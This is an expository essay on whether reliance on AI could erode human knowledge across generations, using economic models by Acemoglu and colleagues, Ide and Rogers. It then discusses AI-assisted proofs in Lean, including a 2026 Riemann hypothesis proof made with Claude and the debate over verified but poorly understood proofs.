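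The short studies may exaggerate the danger because people had little time to adapt to a new tool, and the teachers in Turkey had not yet learned to manage how their pupils used it. Once schools know that pupils ask AI for the answer, they can set more supervised work or use AI tutors that withhold it. Some people also get better at a skill by working with AI, as the best endoscopists in Okumura and colleagues' study appear to have done.

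These experiments may also understate the effect. Everybody in them was surrounded by people who had learned without AI. A teacher who knew the topic taught it to the Turkish pupils before they opened their laptops, and other teachers wrote the solutions that made the tutor version work. The programmers could already write Python. If AI weakens the skills of each new group of learners a little, the full effect will appear only when those learners teach others, and no study has lasted that long.

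Bastani and colleagues compared pupils with and without a chatbot at the same time, so their result does not show whether skill would keep falling from one generation to the next. The difference could equally be a single drop, after which each generation does about as well as the last. If every generation instead learned 17 per cent less than the one before, the fifth would have less than half the skill of the first. A continuing decline of that kind requires something more, such as weaker teachers producing weaker pupils, or employers who stop training people because nobody else does. Economists have built models of how this could happen.

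## Could sensible individual choices destroy knowledge over generations?

A loss of knowledge could continue for generations if people who learn less also leave less for others to learn from. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model in which this happens even though everyone chooses sensibly. In the model, AI gives people good advice, so they put less effort into learning, and each of them is better off at the time. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticize social media posts for presenting the model as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. Whether knowledge collapses in the model depends on how accurate the advice is and how sharply people cut back their learning in response.

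### An unrewarded by-product

In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to a whole community, the way knowing how infections spread is useful to all doctors. Personal knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. Each kind makes the other more valuable, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. A doctor who has noted every symptom still can't choose a treatment without some idea of what the symptoms mean.

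People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who works out why her company's website keeps crashing solves her own problem, and if she posts the explanation online, she adds a little to what all programmers know. Her reward comes almost entirely from the working website, so she ignores the benefit to other programmers when deciding how much effort to make. As a result, people put less effort into learning than would be best for the community, even before AI arrives.

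The AI in the model advises each person about their own case. It can tell the programmer how to fix her website, which is all she wanted, so she has less reason to investigate and nobody posts an explanation. In the basic version of the model, the AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues treat general knowledge as an estimate of something that keeps changing, such as which treatments work against the infections now in circulation. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of that estimate, defined as one divided by the variance (the average squared error). An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. People are right 97 per cent of the time with a stock of 5, 68 per cent with a stock of 1, and 25 per cent with a stock of 0.1.

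From one generation to the next, the stock changes like this:

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

E is the community's pooled effort, measured by the precision it adds, and Σ² is the rate at which knowledge goes stale. Learning raises the stock of knowledge from X to X + E, which leaves an uncertainty of 1/(X + E). Changes in the world then add Σ² to that uncertainty. The next generation inherits a stock equal to one divided by the total uncertainty.

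Suppose Σ² is 0.1. If X and E are both 5, learning raises the stock to 10 and so reduces the uncertainty to 0.1. Change adds another 0.1 to the uncertainty, so the next generation inherits a stock of 1/0.2, which is 5 again. Suppose AI advice then cuts effort to 1. The stock falls to 3.75 in the next generation, then to 3.22 and 2.97, and settles near 2.70. By this measure people have lost nearly half their general knowledge, but they are still right 90 per cent of the time.

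Even if everyone stopped learning, the stock would take two generations to halve, four more to halve again and eight more to halve a third time. These times depend on the choice of 0.1. In a field where nothing went out of date, Σ² would be zero and the stock would never fall, so the model suits knowledge of new diseases or financial markets better than knowledge of geometry. The model also assumes perfect records, so each generation inherits everything its predecessors found out and loses only what changes in the world have made out of date.

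### When less knowledge means less learning

The example so far has kept effort at 1, but in the model a smaller stock of knowledge discourages learning, because studying one's own case is less useful without the general knowledge to interpret it. The stock will recover only if people still make more effort than it takes to maintain what is left.

Maintaining a small stock is easy. The equation implies that the stock stays level when

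E = Σ²X² / (1 − Σ²X)

When Σ² is 0.1, maintaining a knowledge stock of 1 takes effort of 0.11. Maintaining a stock of 0.1 takes only about a hundredth of that, 0.001, because people with little knowledge lose little of it when the world changes.

The effort people make depends on how strongly they respond to its benefits. In the model, the burden of effort e is e^α/α, where α is a number greater than 1, and people add effort until the burden of a little more would equal its benefit. When effort is low, it is proportional to the benefit raised to the power 1/(α − 1), which is the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, for example, a 10 per cent fall in the benefit of learning makes people cut their effort by about a third.

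For small stocks, the benefit of learning is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, cutting the stock to a tenth cuts effort to a tenth. Maintaining the smaller stock takes only a hundredth of the original effort, so the stock grows back. If the elasticity is 8, effort falls to a ten-thousandth, which is too little to maintain the stock, and it shrinks further. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, or α − 1 = 1/4. When α − 1 is below 1/4, a society whose knowledge has fallen close to zero will lose the rest.

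To extend the example and show the difference, suppose AI cuts effort to a fifth of what it would otherwise be at every level of the stock of knowledge, and effort also falls as the stock shrinks. The elasticities are only illustrations.

| Generations after AI arrives | Stock if effort stays at 1 | Stock if elasticity is 2 | Stock if elasticity is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
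| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.51 | 1.65 |
| Long run | 2.70 | 2.49 | 0 |

The three cases look much alike for the first three generations, so someone measuring the stock over that period could not easily tell a harmless adjustment from the start of a collapse.

With an elasticity of 8, the society in this example has two stable states even before AI arrives: a knowledge stock of 5, and knowledge collapse, in which people stop learning and general knowledge falls to zero. The stock returns to 5 unless it falls below a tipping point of about 0.42, after which it drifts to zero. AI that halves effort lowers the better state to about 3.45 and raises the tipping point to about 0.74, so a smaller shock, such as a war or an epidemic, could push the society into collapse. AI that cuts effort to a fifth removes the better state entirely, and knowledge then collapses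 from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the elasticity is above 4, there is some level of AI accuracy beyond which this happens. When AI passes that level, the long-run stock drops suddenly from a positive value to zero rather than shrinking gradually.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in a different model. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people's capacity to adapt, which they maintain by exploring for themselves. This capacity also has a stable high state, a stable low state and a tipping point between them, and the high state disappears when people use AI too much. This agreement only weakly supports the prediction, because both models assume that AI replaces human effort and that people with less ability find it harder to rebuild that ability.

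### How better AI could leave people worse off

More accurate AI advice helps people immediately but harms them later, because they learn less. Suppose a decision succeeds only if people get both the general and the personal part right. Before AI, they get the general part right 97 per cent of the time and the personal part 75 per cent of the time, so 73 per cent of decisions succeed. A good AI system raises the personal figure to 95 per cent, while reduced learning eventually lowers the general figure to 90 per cent, so 85 per cent of decisions succeed. A better system raises the personal figure to 99 per cent, but people learn so little that the general figure falls to 68 per cent, and only 68 per cent of decisions succeed, fewer than before AI. People also save some effort, so they are not quite as badly off as the lower success rate suggests.

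The gains from greater accuracy shrink because an adviser already right 95 per cent of the time has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". The model therefore implies that deliberately making advice less precise could make people better off.

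If the elasticity is below 4, a society can always rebuild from a small stock of general knowledge, but the size of the stock it rebuilds to still depends on AI. If AI advice were perfect, nobody would have any reason to study their own case, so both effort and general knowledge would disappear. No real system will reach this limit, but it shows how much the model depends on assuming that curiosity, professional duty and pay for teaching play no part.

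Better sharing of knowledge always helps in the model, because the same effort benefits more people. However, a community has to share much more to withstand slightly better AI. With an elasticity of 8, a large community would have to pool the learning of about 55 times as many people to raise the collapse threshold by one unit of precision. AI could also improve sharing by finding and combining what people have written. Acemoglu and colleagues include this in an extension and find that the stock of knowledge still vanishes as AI advice becomes perfect, unless sharing improves fast enough to outweigh the fall in effort.

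### When the best experts train fewer beginners

This model assumes perfect records, so it leaves out tacit knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide that focuses on tacit knowledge. In Ide's model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Experts need novices to do routine work, and novices pick up experts' skills by working alongside them.

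In a later version of the model, progress comes from the best experts training more than one novice each. If every expert who runs a project needs three novices, the best third of experts can employ the whole new generation. The novices all become as good as their teachers, so everyone in the next generation is as good as someone in the top third of the last. Now suppose machines take over some routine work and each project needs only two novices. Every novice still has a job, but it now takes the best half of experts to train them all. The average novice learns from a worse teacher, because some of the teachers are less skilled experts who previously had no novices.

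In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of nᶿ, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ measures how far the very best experts surpass the rest. If θ is 0.5 and a generation lasts 20 years, three novices per expert give growth of about 2.8 per cent a year, and two give about 1.7 per cent. Growth therefore depends on how many people learn from the best, as in Henrich's model of toolmakers.

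Novices in the model pay for a place with a good teacher by accepting low wages, but they can't pay enough to prevent this. Their wages can't fall below zero, they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it can neither inspect nor repossess. The best experts therefore don't receive the full value of the training they provide, so they buy machines even when the lost training is worth more than the machines save. Like the programmer who doesn't post her explanation, they make a sensible choice that leaves other people worse off.

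An earlier version of Ide's paper includes a rough estimate of the effect's size. It assumes that output per person normally grows by 2 per cent a year and that 65 per cent of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If AI takes over 30 per cent of novices' tasks, growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points a year. Even if AI also raises output by nearly 12 per cent when companies first adopt it, after about 48 years the economy would be smaller than it would have been without AI. With a lower estimate of how much AI will automate, growth falls by only 0.05 points a year. Ide offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out new kinds of junior work and any help AI gives to innovation.

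Either omission could reverse the result. If AI lets a leading architect run three projects at once, she might employ more beginners in total even though each project needs fewer. New technology can also create tasks for beginners, which speeds up growth in Ide's model. Automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Payroll records suggest that companies have been hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but they don't show who teaches those who find jobs elsewhere.

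The later version also predicts slower progress rather than the loss of a technology. Each generation is still more skilled than the last, but by a smaller margin. In the earlier version, skill can decline, but only if the work left for beginners and the supply of new ideas are together too small to replace the skill lost when each generation retires. Automating part of the beginners' work is much more likely to slow progress than to cause such a decline.

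### Would people really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi object that the threat of collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can face lawsuits, so they will probably keep learning even when a machine answers well. The MIT Stone Center summary similarly says that where training is compulsory, AI would erode collective knowledge without eliminating it.

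An elasticity above 4 seems high for a whole profession, because economists usually find that working hours respond far less than this to a change in pay. But learning may be easier to give up than work, as the Turkish pupils showed when they asked their chatbot for the answers. Compulsory training can also keep people in a classroom without making them think. And a student either takes a medical degree or doesn't, so if the rewards of being a doctor fell gradually, applications might hold up for years and then drop quickly. Kallel and El Louadi argue that researchers should measure how many people stop contributing altogether as well as how much less the others do.

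The model also leaves out that scarcity can make expertise more valuable. When almost nobody could make Fogbank, the US government paid for years of experiments to recover the process. In the model, nobody pays for general knowledge, and people who know little gain little from learning more. The assumption about learning is reasonable for someone who lacks even the basics. It is less convincing for a society with good textbooks and a shortage of engineers, where a young person who masters the subject could earn a high salary.

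In an older model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, scarcity does keep some people learning for themselves. These learners put in effort to find things out, while others copy them with less effort but risk copying something out of date. Copying spreads until the copiers do no better than the learners, so the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. But the learners never die out, because the fewer there are, the more outdated the copies become and the more people gain by investigating for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that adds an AI system to this setting, and a separate model by Baumann and colleagues in which AI can leave people worse off than they were before it. Relying on AI can therefore harm people even if their knowledge doesn't disappear.

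Learners in Rogers' model can work things out from scratch, while those in Acemoglu and colleagues' model need existing knowledge to make learning worthwhile. Real fields probably resemble Rogers' model while they still have teachers and beginners' books, and become more like Acemoglu and colleagues' model as these disappear. If so, shortages would correct a moderate loss of knowledge but might not correct a severe one.

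The best direct evidence that AI reduces people's contributions to general knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Programmers were probably asking the chatbot instead. But some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company websites, and many old questions were hardly worth asking again, so the drop does not show how much new knowledge the community has lost.

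Kallel and El Louadi suggest looking for a later stage of collapse, in which AI's advice gets worse because it depends on human knowledge. This is worth checking, but it doesn't test Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, in which the accuracy of AI's advice stays fixed regardless of the stock of human knowledge. In those equations, decisions get worse because people can no longer use advice that is as accurate as ever. A better test would be to give the same advice to professionals who trained before AI became common and to those who trained afterward, and compare their decisions.

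### A small but steady supply of knowledge

Complete collapse also requires that nothing else adds to general knowledge when people stop learning. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI produces what they call synthetic data, which adds a fixed amount, S, to the stock in each generation:

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E + S))

If S is 1 and people make no effort, the stock settles near 2.70, the same level as when human effort was 1 and AI contributed nothing. The stock can no longer settle at zero, however elastic effort is. More accurate advice still discourages learning and lowers the stock, but can't reduce it below the level that AI maintains by itself.

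Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is most likely to produce real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. In fields where checking is slow or expensive, AI systems may end up training on their own errors. The assumption that AI contributes nothing was already doubtful when the paper appeared, and new mathematics produced by AI has made it harder to defend. Kallel and El Louadi also cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, which any biologist can use. They add that AI can help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that others can read. The community would then benefit more from each hour of effort, even if people put in fewer hours.

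Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the missing supply could come from older people. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Everyone in the basic model is identical and lives for a single period, so nobody has decades of experience or teaches as their main job. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers who had stopped having children of their own played this role in human evolution by helping to raise and teach the young. Robbins points out that such people do not work for the rewards that AI takes away. A retired surgeon who trains residents because she cares about the profession has no reason to stop when AI gives better advice about individual patients.

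Robbins is right about the mathematics, and even a small contribution makes a large difference. Suppose dedicated teachers supply effort of 0.1 in the example above, a fiftieth of the original 5, and nobody else learns anything or adds to the stock. The stock then settles at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its original level, and people get the general part right 67 per cent of the time instead of hardly ever.

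But today's experienced surgeons were once beginners who learned by operating. If the young stop learning, the supply of wise older people will run out in about forty years. Robbins treats that supply as a fact about human populations, but a population can have older people without having older experts. Ide's model helps correct this, because its experts are all former novices. For Robbins's solution to last, some people in each generation have to learn the subject properly while they are young, whether from curiosity, for pay or because a profession requires it. A few might be enough, because collapse in the basic model depends on everyone responding to AI in the same way, and people vary a great deal in what they enjoy learning.

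### Knowledge that people do not have to learn

The extension with synthetic data avoids knowledge collapse, but it does not guarantee that people understand what is known. If AI contributes 5 in each generation and people make no effort, the stock of general knowledge stays at 5 and the general part of every decision is right 97 per cent of the time. Contributions from people and machines count equally in the equation. The model defines general knowledge as the accuracy of a shared estimate, and people could have an accurate estimate without understanding it.

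So AI could cause either of two different losses. In the first, society loses its general knowledge, decisions get worse and even excellent personal advice becomes useless. In the second, the knowledge stored in machines grows while people's understanding declines, and decisions may keep getting better. People would probably notice the first loss because patients would die and investments would fail, but the second could go unnoticed for much longer.

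Acemoglu and colleagues make a good case that AI can weaken people's reasons for learning, but a weaker case for the first kind of loss. That loss requires both that AI adds little to general knowledge and that a person has to combine the general and personal parts of a decision. The second requirement made sense when a system could describe a patient's condition but a doctor had to work out the treatment. A system with both medical knowledge and the patient's history can recommend the treatment itself.

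In the model, general knowledge produced by AI encourages people to learn because it makes studying their own case more worthwhile. A biologist who can look up a protein's predicted shape may well have more reason to investigate what the protein does. But this assumes that people can build on what the AI has found. If a system gives a correct answer that nobody can interpret, or completes the whole task, people have nothing to build on and little reason to learn.

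## Is science already producing results that nobody understands?

Mathematics is the clearest place to look for results that nobody understands, because a computer can verify a proof without anyone following the argument. In other sciences, people who cannot explain a result may reasonably suspect it is wrong. Mathematicians can now use a computer to rule out error and see what they still do not understand.

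### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about such a case in the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by imagining the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours checking the arrangements one by one. In every case, a map containing the arrangement could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours, so there can be no smallest map that needs five, and therefore no such map at all.

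The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians have to be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it, and nobody could survey the computer proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were trusting a machine much as a physicist trusts an instrument, and had changed their idea of what a proof is. The geometer William Thurston explained the unease about the proof differently in 1994. He thought few mathematicians doubted the result, but they wanted to understand why it was true, and the computation did not help them.

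Later work dealt with Tymoczko's worry better than with Thurston's. Four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check the entire argument. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. Someone writing in Lean has to derive even the steps a textbook might call obvious, either from the axioms or from results already in the library. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each derivation. Anyone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement of the theorem, not the proof.

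Fifty years after Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, nobody has found a proof that a person could realistically check by hand. People understand the strategy, but they cannot explain why all 633 cases turn out the same way. People do not always find the ideas behind a computer's result, even after a long time, and in this case there may be no simpler idea to find.

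### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a number x. The hypothesis implies that, once x is above about 2,700, the estimate is never wrong by more than

√x × ln x / 8π

For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula's estimate is off by about 38,000, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most about 1.1 million.

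On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) puts its size at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read.

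The figure of 250,000 pages comes from Alpöge, who generated a prose version of the argument that passed that length and decided it was too unreadable to post. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) correctly applies the figure to written versions of the argument, but a caption in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) equates it with the 17 million lines of code. The confusion is understandable because the code would fill about 280,000 pages at 60 lines to a page.

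Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-made proof in Lean. Volunteers answered them within a day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
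2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran all of it without errors and got the same output.
3. Does the code prove that statement, or only one that looks like it? Someone could slip in a changed definition that makes a theorem trivial. The volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched what Alpöge had proved.
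4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through an exported copy that no malicious code could tamper with. For two of these checkers, there is also a mathematical guarantee that they will never pass an invalid argument, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. One program examined the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

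The result is therefore about as certain as anything in mathematics. But a person could carry out all four checks without learning why the primes behave as Riemann thought. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

### How much people understand so far

Alpöge can describe the strategy of his proof, which descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a root that occurs m times as m roots. So if each of N points is a root that occurs m times, N is at most d/m. Stepanov constructed polynomials with a low d and a high m, which tightly limited the number of points.

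This is hard to carry over because mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and nobody knew a useful way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge has said that Claude was far ahead of him by the end, and he announced the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

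So the proof is partly understood. Its author knows where it came from and roughly why it should work. But someone who understood it fully could also say which steps are essential, how far the method extends and what would go wrong if one of the functions were slightly different. As of early December, nobody has shown that they can do this.

Other people immediately began analysing the proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up just 6.6 per cent of the proof, while the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. They tried to delete everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

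On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000 lines and includes notes for human readers. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition the next day and found no errors. Jay estimates that a written account would take fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming it shrinks in the same proportion as the code. This is a very rough guess, because denser code may need more explanation per line, but a few determined specialists could read a proof of that length.

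Rubinstein has also drafted a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The second version, dated two days after the release, is 265 pages long. In it, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Most of the work remains, but mathematicians can divide up thirteen precise statements much more easily than 17 million lines of code.

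### Two proofs that experts have unpacked

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in estimating how many primes are below x to roughly the square root of x, or x to the power 0.5. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly x to some fixed power below 1, and mathematicians had never proved this for any such power.

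Number theorists had begun to make sense of this proof within two weeks. They included Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who had pioneered some of the techniques it uses. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Radziwiłł says that most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Mathematicians who care mainly about those consequences can therefore reach them through a proof that people can understand, even if the full proof stays obscure for years.

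The second example comes from quantum computing. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that, on most inputs to a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. They had also shown that this would follow from a short statement about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the data T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the data. The statement is that at least one bit always has a fair amount of influence on such a polynomial, unless its value is already nearly settled. If this is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until it can predict the answer. Nobody had been able to prove the statement.

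In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to the Quantum Insider's "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups". The system ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean checked the proof, and Aaronson reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that human experts had gone through and understood it.

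People understood these proofs sooner than Alpöge's, even though these involved less human guidance. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude for months, whereas the startup's system found its proof within three days, and Torres notes that most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt.

The length of a Lean proof is not a reliable guide to whether people can understand it, either. Anthropic has also produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. Yet number theorists have understood the proof since the 1990s. The two papers that completed it are about 130 pages long, although they rely on a lot of earlier work. A huge formal proof may therefore contain an argument that specialists can learn, along with a lot of routine detail.

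The more important difference is probably how much of the argument the experts already knew. Dunn and Radziwiłł recognised their own methods, and specialists in quantum computing had known for years exactly which statement about polynomials they needed. Alpöge's proof draws on so many parts of number theory that perhaps nobody is expert in all of them. His readers also started with code and no explanation. Before announcing an earlier, smaller result about Riemann's zeta function, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examine Claude's work to understand it.

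Alpöge's Riemann proof is also only two weeks old, which is too early to count it as one that people have failed to understand. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, experts were only starting to get answers about the quasi-Riemann proof, which was an easier case.

### Proof indigestion

In August, the mathematician Terence Tao had already warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, writing it up clearly, digesting it, and adding the result to the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. In the digesting stage, other mathematicians absorb the proof's ideas and use them in their own work.

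AI has greatly sped up finding and checking proofs, but the later stages still depend on people, so Tao expects a backlog that he calls "proof indigestion". If experts worked through one of OpenAI's 377 results each week, they would need more than seven years to finish. Specialists in different fields can work at the same time, but there may be another batch next month. Tao points out that a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

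The Riemann proof's fame will probably help people understand it, because hundreds of capable people want to know how it works and whoever explains it well will have an admiring audience. A minor result on the Erdős site may never have a careful reader. That does little harm if nothing is built on the result, but an AI system might use it to prove something else, and then use that to prove more. People who wanted to understand an important theorem could then find that it depended on hundreds of small ones that nobody had thought worth reading.

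Mathematicians had a version of this problem long before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Few people ever understood all of it, and a small group of ageing specialists has spent decades writing a more orderly version so that the knowledge is not lost when they die. But every part of the original proof had an author who could answer questions. Tao (2026) makes a related point in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* about Alpöge, who can at least help others understand the work.

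In the same post, Tao ranks three results by how well people have digested them. All three came out on the same day, and Alpöge worked on each. The first proof, about an idealised fluid without friction, is readable. The second, about a fluid with friction, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is the least digested. AI helped heavily with all three, so AI assistance alone doesn't make a proof unintelligible. The first paper had three authors and the second had two, and both teams included a specialist in fluid equations who could help explain what they had found.

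Even a readable text can be misleading. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another version of the problem about fluids with friction, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two do not correspond, so people were reading an argument that Lean had not checked. A guide to the Riemann proof could have the same fault, and somebody could find out only by comparing the guide with the code closely enough to understand both.

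Good style can also get in the way of learning. Tao observes that human authors tend to slow down or apologise where they found an argument hard, which shows readers where to concentrate. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, and a more polished version might make every step look equally easy. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's papers. Readers may miss out on this kind of tacit knowledge even when the proof is complete.

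In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) also raised a concern about what happens to a field when a machine solves its central problem, using the equations of fluid flow as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, so a proof about the equations would hardly change what they do. Mathematicians valued the problem mostly because attempts to solve it produced new methods. An AI-generated answer that taught nobody anything could spoil the problem as a source of further progress.

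### Is it a proof if nobody can follow it?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a real solution to a mathematical problem has to be both a logical proof and an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof alone, which De Toffoli and Duede think does not solve the problem at all.

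They also acknowledge the opposite failure, in which an argument is intelligible but unreliable. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, people using AI models had reported problems in it about eight hours later. Readers could follow and judge Masullo's ideas, but they could not rely on his conclusion.

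In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a later article about the Riemann proof itself, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof normally frees people from having to take anyone's word for a result. Mathematicians trust each other all the time, but in principle any of them can check the argument alone. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof has not followed the argument.

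This is close to Tymoczko's objection, which better checking has weakened. Anyone with a good computer can now repeat the test with programs by several authors, and an error would go unnoticed only if all of them had made the same mistake. That is much safer than trusting a single expert and gives people a better reason to believe the theorem, though they still cannot explain why it is true.

"Empty" therefore seems too strong. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now use those theorems without the assumption. They also know that Stepanov's approach can work for whole numbers, which would have been a bold guess a few months ago. The people who reinvented Fogbank, the warhead material, had a similar advantage, because they knew a working process existed.

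Both sides accept that the result is correct and that people do not yet properly understand its proof. They disagree about whether people must understand an argument before it can be called a "proof" and earn the credit that goes with it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, faces the same question. Forshaw quotes its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided. Mathematicians would help readers by at least labelling results as verified or understood.

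### Will people extract the ideas?

Most of the mathematicians who have commented expect the proof's ideas to become clear eventually. Alpöge thinks that much shorter arguments will follow fairly quickly. Torres reports that Aaronson expects the work of distilling the ideas to take years, and Tao expects it to take "some time". The shorter rewrite that Sernau's team released after five days supports this view, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer. The proof of the four-colour theorem was also shortened, but it remained hard to understand because it relied on a long list of similar cases. Most of the Riemann proof instead consists of known theories and a strategy that Alpöge can already outline, which makes it a better candidate for a human explanation.

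Mathematicians are also more positive about AI than outsiders might expect. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found their responses "generally positive and encouraging", though he was writing before the Riemann proof appeared. Many argue that solving problems was never the real aim. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product, which each reader has to rebuild. On this view, AI makes theorems easy to produce and leaves mathematicians the part that matters, which is understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians get as much credit for a compelling explanation as they used to get for a new proof.

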